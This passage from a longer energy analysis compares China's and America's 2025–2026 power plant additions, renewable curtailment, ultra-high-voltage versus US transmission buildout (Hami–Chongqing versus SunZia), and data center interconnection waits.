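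Subtracting 494 TWh from the expected output of the new plants leaves about 560 TWh a year, an average of 64 GW. This did not appear as unsold electricity, because when supply grows faster than demand, coal plants run for fewer hours and grid operators turn away more wind and solar. According to the China Electricity Council, which represents the country's power companies, the increase in output from wind, solar and biomass equalled 97.1% of the increase in total consumption, so other sources had hardly any growth to supply (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*).

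American demand grew by 2%, or about 87 TWh. Subtracting that from the 100 TWh of new supply leaves 13 TWh, an average of 1.5 GW, which closures of old plants could easily offset. But data centers caused about half of the demand growth, so some of the new supply went to them. Adding their share back gives about 57 TWh, or 6.5 GW, available to data centers from one year's additions. For China, where BloombergNEF expects data centers to cause 6% of demand growth, the same calculation gives about 590 TWh, or 67 GW.

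| 2025 additions | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each country reports them | 543 GW | 53 GW | 10 |
| Without batteries, with rooftop solar | 543 GW | 43 GW | 13 |
| Average output over a year | 120 GW | 11 GW | 11 |
| Firm capacity on a winter evening, without batteries | 103 GW | 5 GW | 21 |
| Firm capacity on a winter evening, with batteries | 143 GW | 16 GW | 9 |
| Average output left for data centers | 67 GW | 6.5 GW | 10 |

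The ratio stays near ten through most of these steps, but the amounts shrink. China's 543 GW falls to 67 GW that data centers could have used, which is still many times the few gigawatts that Chinese AI draws. The equivalent American figure, 6.5 GW, is less than the roughly 10 GW that American AI data centers used on average in 2025. Existing American gas plants could run for more hours, so the country could supply more energy than the last row would imply, except when demand is near its peak.

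Growth in peak demand uses up most of China's new firm capacity. In February 2026, the China Electricity Council expected the country to add over 400 GW of capacity that year but only about 100 GW of "effective" generating capacity, about the same as the expected rise in peak demand (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). That would leave spare firm capacity roughly unchanged, so if Chinese AI suddenly needed tens of gigawatts more than planners expected, most of it would have to come from existing spare capacity.

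The United States may be adding firm capacity more slowly than peak demand is expected to grow. It added about 16 GW in 2025, while utilities told NERC they expect summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, or about 22 GW a year. The gap could be smaller, because NERC's forecast covers parts of Canada and includes data centers that may never open.

### China's slowdown in 2026

China's capacity grew by about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, to 4,160 GW. The increase was about a third smaller than in the same months of 2025, and solar accounts for nearly all of the difference.

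| Added from January to October (GW) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 253 | about 130 |
| Wind | 70 | about 70 |
| Everything else | 75 | about 70 |
| Total | 398 | about 270 |

The 2026 figures are differences between rounded totals and are net of plant closures. The Council's count of new plants, which doesn't subtract closures, shows no slowdown outside solar. Lin (2026) reports in *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* that China added 250 GW in the first nine months, of which 170 GW was wind and solar. The other 80 GW is more than China added from sources other than wind and solar in the first ten months of 2025. Because the slowdown was in solar, which produces little electricity per gigawatt, the expected yearly output of the additions fell by only about a fifth, and new firm capacity hardly fell.

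Solar additions fell mainly because the government changed how solar power is priced. Grid companies used to buy most wind and solar output at a price linked to the local benchmark for coal power. In February 2025 the government announced that projects completed from June 1 would sell their power at market prices. Developers can still bid for contracts that stabilize the price of part of their output. They receive the difference when the market price is below the agreed price and pay the difference when it is above. Output not covered by a contract sells at the market price, which can be very low at midday in provinces that already have a lot of solar.

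Developers rushed to finish before the deadline and connected about 93 GW of solar in May 2025 alone. Some of those projects would otherwise have been finished in later months, so the 2025 total overstates China's long-run pace. The China Electricity Council lowered its forecast for 2026 from over 400 GW to over 350 GW, according to National Business Daily's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). Reaching 350 GW would require adding about 80 GW in the last two months of 2026, which looks achievable because China added about 145 GW in the same months of 2025.

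Growth in electricity consumption also slowed, from more than 5% in each of the first two quarters to 1.6% in the third, when central and eastern China had a cooler summer and heavy industry's demand grew more slowly. The Council expects consumption to grow by 4–4.5% for the year, or about 430 TWh.

Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 full-power hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier. This is an 8% drop, from about 36% of capacity to 33%. Nearly all of the drop occurred because average capacity over those months was roughly 13% higher than a year earlier, while demand rose by about 4%.

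Not all of those lost hours are spare power, because the average falls whenever solar's share of capacity grows, even when the grid takes everything the panels produce. But coal plants did have room to run more. Their output in July, August and September was down from the same months of 2025, and the Energy Administration puts their share of generation in the first nine months at 49.1%.

### Curtailed wind and solar

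Renewable curtailment is available wind or solar output that goes unused because the grid cannot take it. Two nonprofits, Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimated that China curtailed 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier (Howe and Varadhan, 2026, *China leads wave of clean power wastage as grids globally hit limits*). That is an average of 83 GW, and about three-quarters of the electricity all the world's data centers used in 2025. It also exceeded the growth in Chinese electricity demand over the same six months, which was 258 TWh according to *China wastes more clean energy than power demand growth* (China Economic Review, 2026).

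The estimate is far above the government's figures. If Chinese wind and solar delivered about 1,250 TWh in those months, the estimate implies that more than a fifth of their potential output was wasted. It is less certain than a meter reading because outside researchers have to estimate what the plants could have produced. But the official rate is incomplete too, because China's power system plan for 2026–2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, excludes curtailment at projects that supply nearby users directly. The true amount is probably between the official figure and 360 TWh, and even half of 360 TWh would be several times what Chinese AI uses.

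Much of the waste occurs in the northwest, which has strong sun and wind but relatively few large customers. Kok (2026), in *China's coal power lock-in*, attributes it both to a shortage of long-distance lines and to contracts that protect coal plants. These contracts guarantee a coal plant a certain volume of sales, so it may keep running at midday while a nearby solar farm shuts off. Coal plants that heat cities in winter also can't easily stop.

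Curtailment discourages new construction. A solar farm that has a fifth of its output curtailed loses at least a fifth of its sales, and it often has to sell the rest when prices are lowest. This makes the move to market pricing harder for developers in the provinces with the best sites.

Data centers could use some of this electricity, for example through a dedicated line from a nearby wind or solar farm. By the end of September 2026, 24 provinces had published rules for such connections, but local governments had approved only 12 for computing facilities, according to Wang (2026), in *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*. Curtailment peaks on sunny or windy days, so a data center would still need another supply the rest of the time. A company could instead run its chips only when there was surplus power, but the expensive chips would then be idle for most of the year.

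### The record year planned in the United States

At the start of 2026, American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of nameplate capacity that year, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. If they completed all of it, the new plants would generate about 150 TWh a year, an average of 17 GW, and provide roughly 25 GW of firm capacity, mostly from batteries. The nameplate total would be close to the 100 GW a year that OpenAI has proposed as a national target.

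Developers will probably complete less than the 86 GW they have planned. For 2025, they planned about 63 GW and completed 53 GW, or 84%. The same share of 86 GW would be 72 GW.

Batteries have made the clearest progress. Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports that large batteries reached 55.7 GW at the end of September, after adding 18.2 GW in twelve months. About 14 GW of those additions probably came in 2026, a little over half of the year's plan. DiGangi's *Solar capacity up 20% from last summer* (2026) cites an EIA estimate that implies around 12–15 GW of solar additions by the summer, about a third of the plan. American developers tend to finish many projects in December, so the full year could still be strong despite a weak first half.

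A growing share of new solar capacity has batteries at the same site, so it can store cheap midday output and sell it after sunset. Among large solar plants, the share was over 16% of the capacity that developers added in the first nine months of 2026, and it is above 30% in plans for 2027 and 2028, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026).

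If China adds 350 GW in 2026 and the United States 72 GW, China's additions will be about five times as large, down from about ten times in 2025. Part of the change comes from deadlines. China's came in June 2025, while American developers had a reason to hurry in 2026. Under a July 2025 budget law, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or begin operating by the end of 2027, to receive federal tax credits. Projects that started in time generally have four years to finish, so construction should stay high for several years and may then drop sharply. The law kept credits for batteries and nuclear plants for longer, but restricted them for projects that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers.

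Federal permitting has had the opposite effect. In 2025 the Interior Department began sending routine decisions on wind and solar to senior officials, and the government ordered several offshore wind farms to stop work, which resumed after courts allowed it. These steps most affect projects on federal land or in federal waters, but projects on private land can also need federal wildlife or wetland permits. On November 19, 2026, the Senate approved a bill to speed up permits, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026). The solar industry's trade group has been pressing Congress to pass it.

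Apart from batteries, firm capacity in the United States may barely grow. Lewis (2026) reported in *EIA* that EIA data showed fossil fuel capacity falling over the following twelve months while developers added about 83 GW of renewables and storage. The Energy Department has used emergency orders to keep some coal plants open past their closing dates, which preserves firm capacity but doesn't add any.

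### Plans to 2030

China's official plan raises total capacity from 3,890 GW in 2025 to 5,400 GW in 2030. That is an average increase of about 300 GW a year, well below the 2025 pace and somewhat below the forecast for 2026. But China often exceeds its targets. In 2020 it promised 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030, and it reached that level in 2024.

| China's capacity (GW) | 2025 | Plan for 2030 |
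|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 1,840 | over 2,800 |
| Hydropower, including pumped storage | 450 | about 570 |
| Nuclear | 60 | about 110 |
| Total | 3,890 | 5,400 |
| Battery-type storage, counted separately in 2025 | 136 | 300 |

The plan sets a national goal of using about 90% of wind and solar output, and at least 85% in the provinces with the lowest targets. Planners previously expected the grid to take nearly all of it. If wind and solar plants deliver about 4,000 TWh in 2030, a 90% rate would leave another 450 TWh or so unused.

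New reactors are especially useful for data centers because they run day and night. Another 50 GW of nuclear capacity would generate about 390 TWh a year, more than twice the growth in electricity use that the IEA projects for Chinese data centers between 2024 and 2030.

The plan gives no total for coal. It calls for "reasonable" control of coal capacity, the completion of coal plants already in the national plan, and a gradual shift of coal plants toward backup. Many of the plants now opening received approval after the shortages of 2021 and 2022. The plan's other targets leave room for about 1,850–1,890 GW of coal and gas in 2030, which would be 360–400 GW more than the roughly 1,490 GW in 2025. If the 2030 total includes batteries, which the 2025 total did not, the increase shrinks to 65–100 GW.

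The difference matters for Goldman Sachs's forecast of 400 GW of spare capacity. On the higher reading, China would add more than 110 GW a year of capacity other than wind and solar, enough to meet even the stricter definition of "spare". On the lower reading, it would add 50–60 GW a year and need its new batteries to cover much of the growth in peak demand.

Chinese planners consider the system fairly tight. The only binding target among the plan's 16 main ones is to raise an "adequacy" ratio from below 1.1 in 2025 to above 1.1 by 2030. The plan doesn't define this ratio, but it is presumably dependable supply divided by peak demand. If so, officials think dependable supply exceeded peak demand by less than 10% in 2025, well below the 27–36% calculated by simply leaving out wind and solar. They may be assuming dry reservoirs, coal plants under repair and limits on electricity trade between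 provinces. A margin that small would leave much less room for new data centers than the crude estimate of 90–275 GW, at least at the worst hour of the year.

Officials have nevertheless planned for a large increase in computing. Wang reports that the Energy Administration expects computing to use at least 100 TWh more each year from 2026 to 2030, reaching 800 TWh, or about 6% of national consumption. That yearly increase equals an average draw of about 11 GW, more than all Chinese AI drew in 2025. The 2030 figure is nearly three times the roughly 275 TWh that the IEA's projection implies for Chinese data centers. The Energy Administration probably counts more kinds of computing, since its numbers imply up to 300 TWh of use in 2025, while the IEA's imply about 100 TWh in 2024.

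The same forecast implies total consumption of about 13,300 TWh in 2030, or growth of around 5% a year. Computing would account for about a sixth of that growth. Even if non-fossil sources reach their planned 50% of generation, coal and gas plants would have to generate several hundred TWh more than in 2025.

The United States has no comparable national plan, so its outlook depends on what companies propose to build. If they added 70 GW a year for the five years to 2030, the total would be 350 GW, a little under a quarter of China's planned increase. Batteries should be a growing part of that total. Joule Post cites a forecast that American storage will grow from just over 200 GWh in the third quarter of 2026 to 708 GWh by 2030.

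Gas is the main source of new firm capacity that American companies hope to build. Global Energy Monitor counted roughly 250 GW of gas plants in development at the start of 2026, about a third of which would supply data centers on site. If all were built, they could cover most of the growth in peak demand that utilities forecast. But developers planned to finish only 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026, and at that rate 250 GW would take about 40 years. Many proposals lack a turbine, a customer or financing, and turbine makers have long waiting lists. Nuclear will add little by 2030 because the United States has no large reactors close to completion, and the three closed plants that owners are reopening total only about 2 GW.

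## How fast each country builds long-distance transmission

Much of the wind and solar power that China wastes is in the northwest, more than a thousand miles from its largest cities. China has spent nearly two decades building high-voltage lines to carry power that far. The United States has few comparable lines, and most of those it has built recently run at lower voltages.

### Why high voltage reduces losses

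The power a line carries equals its voltage multiplied by its current (P = VI). The current heats the wires, and the power lost as heat depends on the square of the current and the wires' resistance, R:

loss = I²R = (P ÷ V)² × R

Doubling the voltage halves the current for the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter.

SunZia, a new line from New Mexico to Arizona, is 552 miles long and has a capacity of 3,000 MW, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2026). It carries direct current, with one set of wires at +525 kilovolts (kV) and the other at −525 kV, so the voltage between them is 1,050 kV. Wires of the type in the filing have a resistance of roughly 16 ohms over that distance, out and back. The table shows how much power the same wires would lose carrying 3,000 MW at other voltages.

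| Voltage | Current | Power lost as heat | Share of 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±262.5 kV | 5,710 amperes | 520 MW | 17% |
| ±525 kV (SunZia) | 2,860 amperes | 130 MW | 4% |
| ±800 kV | 1,875 amperes | 56 MW | 2% |

The stations that convert between alternating and direct current lose roughly another 1% of the power at each end. They are also expensive, so direct current usually makes sense only for lines at least several hundred miles long.

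An ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line operates at about 800 kV or more for direct current, or 1,000 kV for alternating current. A typical Chinese ±800 kV line can carry 8 GW. The largest, a ±1,100 kV line from Xinjiang in the far northwest to Anhui in the east, can carry 12 GW over about 2,000 miles. The United States has no UHV lines. Its highest-voltage lines carry alternating current at 765 kV.

### Miles and money

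China had 43 ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines in service by July 2026, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Business Sweden's *State Grid UHV construction project* reports that State Grid, the government-owned company that runs the grid in most of the country, had completed 38 UHV projects by the end of 2024. More are under construction, including lines from Gansu to Zhejiang, due in 2027, and from southeastern Tibet to Guangdong.

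The national plan for 2026–2030 calls for about 15 new ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines, according to SteelOrbis' *China's NDRC issues 15th Five-Year Plan to build new-type power system* (2026). If they average 1,000 miles and 8 GW, China will add about 3,000 miles and 24 GW a year. State Grid expects 15 new lines to raise its capacity to move power between provinces by 35%, according to Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026).

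American counts usually start at 345 kV, less than half the voltage of a UHV line. *Fewer New Miles*, a Grid Strategies report (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025), counted nearly 4,000 miles of new lines at 345 kV and above in 2013 but only 322 in 2024. The 2024 figure was too low because the federal data were incomplete. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which supported the report, later corrected it to 888 miles and the 2023 figure to about 450.

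Grid Strategies says the United States needs about 5,000 miles of new transmission lines a year. It based that number on an Energy Department study in which the cheapest grid for 2050 has at least twice the transmission capacity of 2020. pv magazine USA's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025) points out that this grid relies heavily on renewables. The United States could manage with fewer new lines if it burned more gas near its cities. Still, utilities had only 7,098 miles planned or under construction through 2032, or about 890 a year, so they weren't planning to build much faster than they did in 2024.

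American utilities build many shorter lines. The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), a draft for public comment, found that they completed an average of 9,400 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2024, including upgrades and rebuilds. About two-thirds operated at 69 or 138 kV, and only 4% at 500 kV or above. Utilities completed an average of only 150 miles a year of lines connecting one region to another.

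Aging equipment was the main reason for about a fifth of those miles. FERC's *State of the Markets 2025* (2026) reports a higher share for 2025, with just under 2,000 of the roughly 7,000 completed miles built mainly to renew old equipment. A rebuilt line can carry more power than the one it replaces, but much of this work keeps existing capacity in service.

China's State Grid plans to spend 4 trillion yuan ($574 billion) from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer. It spent a record 650 billion yuan (about $93 billion) in 2025. The US Energy Department puts the cost of American lines completed from 2016 to 2024 at about $13 billion a year. The actual gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, because State Grid's budget includes local distribution networks, while the American figure excludes them and any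 projects that didn't report a cost.

### Two lines from proposal to operation

China's five-year plan of March 2021 listed a line from Hami, in Xinjiang, to the southwestern city of Chongqing as a project to study. The central government approved it in 2023, State Grid began construction that August, and the line entered service in June 2025. It is about 1,400 miles long and can carry 8 GW. The four years from the plan to the start of service slightly understate how long the process took, because planners had discussed another line out of Xinjiang before 2021.

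The plans for the line included about 10 GW of wind and solar and 4 GW of coal at the sending end. State Grid expects the line to deliver around 36 TWh a year, an average of 4.1 GW. On a windless night, the coal plants could supply perhaps 3.4 GW, less than half the line's capacity.

SunZia took far longer. Development began in 2008, according to Groom (2026), in *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise* describes what followed:

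- **2009–2012:** The Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the federal land on the route, began its review. The Defense Department accepted the bureau's preferred route in 2011, on the condition that part of it moved north. It withdrew its support in 2012 because a missile range feared the line would interfere with tests.
- **2013–2015:** A military research laboratory studied the conflict. The agencies agreed in 2014 to bury five miles of the line, and the bureau approved the project in January 2015.
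- **2018–2020:** New Mexico's utility regulator dismissed SunZia's application because it didn't specify the route precisely enough. The developer consulted conservation groups and proposed a new route that avoided more of the missile range and reduced the risk to sandhill cranes.
- **2021–2023:** New Mexico and Arizona approved the new route. The bureau carried out another environmental review and approved the changes in May 2023.

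The developer also replaced the two alternating-current lines in its original design with a single direct-current line, which required new reliability studies. Construction began in September 2023. Two tribes and two conservation groups sued a few months later over the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley, but the courts let work continue. The line was energized in 2025, and the whole project, including its wind farm, was operational in June 2026.

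| | Hami–Chongqing | SunZia |
|---|---|---|
| Start of planning | 2021 | 2008 |
| Start of construction | August 2023 | September 2023 |
| In service | June 2025 | June 2026, including the wind farm |
| Length | 1,400 miles | 550 miles |
| Capacity | 8 GW | 3 GW |
| Expected average delivery | 4.1 GW | about 1.2 GW |

Crews started work on the two lines within weeks of each other. State Grid built faster, even though its line was longer. But most of the difference in total time came from planning and approval, which took a little over two years in China and 15 years in the United States.

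### What took the time

China's central government decides which major lines the country needs, and State Grid can finance, build and operate them. Provinces still negotiate over routes, prices and how much power they will take, but a line in the national plan has a builder and strong political support from the start. Regulators set a transmission price, which buyers pay on top of the price of the electricity. Landowners receive compensation but have little chance of stopping a national project in court.

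An American developer usually needs approval from every state the line crosses, and from federal agencies if it crosses federal land. A state in the middle has little reason to approve a line that mainly serves its neighbors. Shreve and colleagues contrast this with interstate gas pipelines, which FERC can approve along their whole route. They cite 530 miles of new high-capacity pipelines in 2024, compared with 322 miles of high-voltage lines. The corrected figure for high-voltage lines is 888 miles, which is more than the pipeline mileage. Their argument about authority may still be right, but the mileage figures no longer support it.

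Disagreements over who pays can stop a line before it reaches a permit hearing. A new line may lower prices in one region and raise them in another, and each region would rather the other paid for it. FERC has required neighboring regions to coordinate their planning since 2011, but by 2025 this coordination had produced no interregional lines.

SunZia avoided much of this dispute because its developer financed the line and recovers the cost from the customers that use it. Millar describes the arrangement, which FERC approved in 2024, in *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability*. California's grid operator controls the line, although it is outside California. Paying for a line this way works when a project has one large power source and willing buyers, but it works less well when the line would bring small benefits to millions of people.

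Lawsuits and local opposition can delay a line by years even after regional planners approve it. Planners approved Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin, in 2011. It entered service in 2024, after a long legal fight over its path through a wildlife refuge. S&P Global (2025) reports that a ballot initiative and legal challenges in Maine delayed a 145-mile line from Canada by about two years and added more than $500 million to its cost.

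American companies can build quickly when these problems don't arise. Planners approved a 33-mile line in North Dakota and a 13-mile line in Ohio in 2022, and both were complete by the end of 2024. Each lay within one state and one utility's territory, so it was clear who would approve it and who would pay. Texas did the same on a much larger scale when it built thousands of miles of lines to its windy west and spread the cost among customers across most of the state. Those lines explain much of the national peak in 2013.

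### Federal reforms

FERC's Order No. 1920, issued in 2024, requires grid planners to look at least 20 years ahead and to count a wider range of benefits when they evaluate lines. Many regions received extra time to comply, and New England has until June 2027. Several regions have already approved large plans under their own rules. For example, the Midwestern grid operator MISO approved $21.8 billion of projects in 2024, including a network of 765 kV lines.

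Congress has since passed the bill to speed up permits. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 in November 2026 (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026, *Senate passes landmark permitting deal*). The bill expands federal authority over interstate lines, shortens the deadlines for environmental reviews and limits when opponents can sue. The House then passed it, and as of December 2, 2026, it was awaiting President Trump's signature (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*).

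As introduced, the Senate permitting bill would let FERC issue permits for transmission lines that serve the public interest. It would also end federal rules that give existing utilities the first right to build certain lines (DiGangi, 2026, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*). Ending those rules could bring in more competitors, since existing utilities built 98% of the circuit-miles completed from 2016 to 2024. Senators later amended the bill to address concerns about FERC's authority and consultation with tribes.

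A law like this might have saved SunZia several years by offering an alternative to state approval and speeding up the second federal review. It would have helped less with the missile range, where two federal agencies disagreed over the route. Even with faster permits, a line first proposed in 2027 would probably not open until the early 2030s. Yew and Wen cite an IEA estimate that building a line in advanced economies takes four to eight years.

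In August 2026, the Energy Department dropped three proposed "national interest" corridors. Designating them could have allowed FERC to approve transmission lines there that states had blocked. The permitting bill, as introduced, would abolish such corridors because FERC would no longer need them.

### "East Data, West Compute"

China can also reduce the distance its electricity has to travel by moving the computing. In 2022 the government approved eight national computing hubs under a program called "East Data, West Compute". Four are in or near the main population centers of the east and south, or around Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where power and land are cheaper. Companies in the east send data over fiber-optic cables to data centers in the west for processing.

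Planners want new data centers built in the west, near the power supply, because fiber-optic cables are far cheaper than transmission lines. Li reports that China's computing centers used about 170 TWh in 2025. Officials expect 800 TWh in 2030, which would add 72 GW to the average draw. If all the new data centers were in the east and relied on western power, a rough calculation suggests China would need about 17 more lines like Hami–Chongqing, more than it plans to build for all purposes. A lower forecast of 526 TWh, which China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026) attributes to the Beijing Institute of Technology, would still require about ten.

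A signal takes roughly 25 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to the Ningxia hub and back, because light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and cables don't follow a straight line. The Chinese government's target for delays between hubs is 20 milliseconds. This delay doesn't affect training an AI model in one western data center, and a chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice it. Online games, financial trading and machine control can need faster responses, so their computing tends to stay closer to users.

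The program has drawn investment, but many early sites had too few customers. Officials said in 2024 that the hubs had more than 1.95 million server racks, about 63% of them filled. Even filled racks can sit idle, and in July 2025 Reuters reported that utilization at Chinese data centers was around 20–30% and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus computing capacity. Local governments had approved sites to attract investment before they had found customers, and some customers preferred sites near their data and engineers. Demand has grown since then, so these figures may overstate the present surplus.

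Companies are still investing in the west. In August 2026, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed deals for 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion) with companies including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon. The total includes factories and chip testing as well as computing centers. But one of China's largest new AI clusters, with 100,000 domestic AI chips, opened in Zhengzhou, a central city that receives power from the northwest. Its developers apparently preferred using transmitted power there to building the cluster closer to the power source.

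Data centers in the west also aren't guaranteed renewable power around the clock, and coal still provides much of the backup. The government has asked new data centers in the hubs to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewables, but they can meet part of that with certificates bought from wind and solar farms elsewhere.

AI training could adapt to the power supply better than most uses of electricity. In China Daily's *AI rewiring how China's energy is managed* (2026), Wang Hongzhi, the head of China's National Energy Administration, says data centers are shifting training and other non-urgent work to off-peak hours.

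### Underused lines and upgraded ones

Some Chinese UHV lines carry much less than their nameplate capacity. The ±800 kV line from Jiuquan, in Gansu, to Hunan opened in 2017 with a capacity of 8 GW, but for several years it carried at most about 5 GW. Hunan's grid was too weak to withstand the sudden loss of 8 GW if the line failed. State Grid later reinforced the grid with UHV alternating-current lines. A line may also run below capacity because it opened before the power plants meant to supply it.

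Provinces that receive the power may not want all of it. They protect their own coal plants, and they often need electricity most in the evening, while western solar farms produce it at midday. Building a new line doesn't determine what price they pay or who must cut output when both ends have a surplus. Some of the west's curtailed power will therefore stay there even if State Grid builds every line in its plan.

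Low average use alone is weak evidence that a transmission line is wasteful. SunZia, for example, will probably average about 40% of its capacity because it mainly carries wind power. A better test is whether a line is full when the sending region has spare power and the receiving region needs it. Jiuquan–Hunan failed that test in its early years because the limit on how much power it could carry applied even on windy days.

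The United States also has less need for very long lines because pipelines can carry its plentiful gas to power plants near cities and data centers. In 2025 FERC approved about 7.3 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity, which could fuel around 45 GW of efficient power plants if all the gas went to them. Much of it will go to exports and other customers instead, and power plants also need turbines, but comparing transmission lines alone leaves out the energy that pipelines carry.

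American operators can also get more out of the lines they have. A line's limit often depends on heat, because hot wires stretch and sag toward the ground. Heat rises with the square of the current, so a wire that can safely handle twice as much heat can carry about 41% more current. Two methods use this:

- **Reconductoring** replaces the wires but usually keeps the towers. Modern wires with a carbon-fiber or other composite core sag less when hot, and some can carry about twice as much current as the wires they replace. The work often takes one to three years and seldom needs a new route.
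- **Dynamic line rating** uses sensors and weather data to calculate how much current a line can safely carry at a given moment. Older ratings assume hot, still air, but even a light wind cools the wires. Gains of 10–30% are common, although they shrink in the hot, calm weather that often accompanies peak demand.

Grid Strategies' count of 888 miles leaves out reconductored lines, so it misses some of the capacity that utilities add. The Energy Department is now financing this work. Its *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026) lists a $1.6 billion loan guarantee to reconductor and rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of lines in five states, and a $3.3 billion loan for more than 2,800 miles in Texas, some of them new.

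These upgrades help most on lines shorter than about 50 miles. On longer alternating-current lines, voltage and stability usually set a lower limit than heat, so better wires add less capacity. The upgrades can relieve a bottleneck between a power plant and a nearby cluster of data centers, often years before a new line could open, but they can't replace long-distance lines like SunZia. Utilities also usually have to switch off a line while crews replace its wires, and these outages are hardest to schedule on the busiest parts of the grid.

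## How long a data center waits for power

A new data center can wait years for power even where the grid has spare power plants and strong transmission lines, because the studies, contracts and construction needed to connect it, together called interconnection, have to come first. In Virginia, a developer can expect about seven years from planning to a working connection, although the building itself usually takes 18 to 36 months.

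### The American process, step by step

A data center is a retail customer, so its developer applies to the local utility, and state regulators oversee most of the terms. Procedures differ between utilities, but they usually follow five steps:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will need and how quickly its demand will grow. Many utilities ask for a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.
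2. **Study.** Engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another piece of equipment fails.
3. **Upgrades.** If something would overload, the utility designs and prices a solution, which could be a larger transformer, a new substation or a new line. Many developers withdraw when they see the cost.
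4. **Contract.** The developer and the utility agree on who pays for the upgrades, how much power the site may draw and how much it must pay for even if it uses less.
5. **Energizing.** The utility builds the upgrades, tests the connection and switches it on, often in stages.

Construction can take longer than all the paperwork, partly because transformers and other grid equipment have long delivery times. A utility can't always start early, since other customers may have to pay for a substation if the data center never opens.

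Power plants go through a different process. Their developers usually apply to the regional grid operator under federal rules, because a plant sends power into the transmission system. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. The median time from request to agreement was 34.2 months for agreements signed in 2023. Articles about AI often mistakenly quote these figures as waits for data centers.

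The two processes still affect each other. A utility may have a line ready for a data center but not enough firm capacity to serve it, while a new power plant nearby waits in the queue for generators.

### Why the queues overstate demand

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centers in October 2025, according to Works in Progress. The state's record peak demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. The requests were almost three times the 50 GW that Anthropic thought American AI would need by 2028.

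Many of these data centers will never be built. A developer that wants one site may apply in several places and keep the best offer. Others apply before they have a customer, hoping to sell a site that already has access to power. Developers had even more reason to apply early when utilities handled requests in the order they arrived.

Requests for power can fall sharply when data centers have to make a financial commitment. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been real and moved to states with easier terms, but most probably were not.

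Withdrawals also slow the projects that remain. If a project that needs a new line withdraws, engineers have to restudy a second project that was planned on the assumption that the line would exist, and the second project's developer may have to pay for the line. In an extreme case among power plants, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already operating. Grid operators now often study many projects together, so that one withdrawal has less effect on the others.

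PJM has no queue for large users. Utilities send it forecasts of new large loads, and it judges how likely each load is to appear (PJM 2026). Its forecasts can therefore shrink quickly, as they did in autumn 2026, when lower estimates from utilities removed most of the need for its backstop purchase.

### Waits by region

Data centers would still face real delays even if queues were much shorter. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares lead times from planning to connection in 11 data center regions, three of them American.

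| Area | Operating data centers | Planned | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW | 7 years |
| Atlanta | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 5 years |
| Dallas | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 2.5 years |

In Dallas, getting power takes about as long as building a data center, so the grid may add little delay. In Virginia, the grid adds roughly four to five and a half years. The wait for power is even longer in Amsterdam and Tokyo, at 10 years, while in Mumbai it is two years.

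These lead times are typical, but a particular site can get power much sooner. A developer that buys an old factory or power plant may inherit a large grid connection, and a company that applied in 2020 could be near the front of the line. The figures apply best to a new site of several hundred megawatts whose developer has just started looking for power.

Several grid operators, including those that serve Virginia and Texas, have moved to a "first-ready, first-served" rule, which puts projects with land, permits and money ahead of earlier requests that lack them. This should help serious developers, but it can't shorten the wait for transformers.

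### How China connects a data center

A Chinese developer first registers the investment with the local government, which also handles land and environmental approval. A large project then needs an energy review before construction can begin. Under rules that took effect in 2023, the provincial government reviews any project that uses more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, which for a data center is an average draw of only about 9 MW. Since September 2025 the review has also covered carbon emissions.

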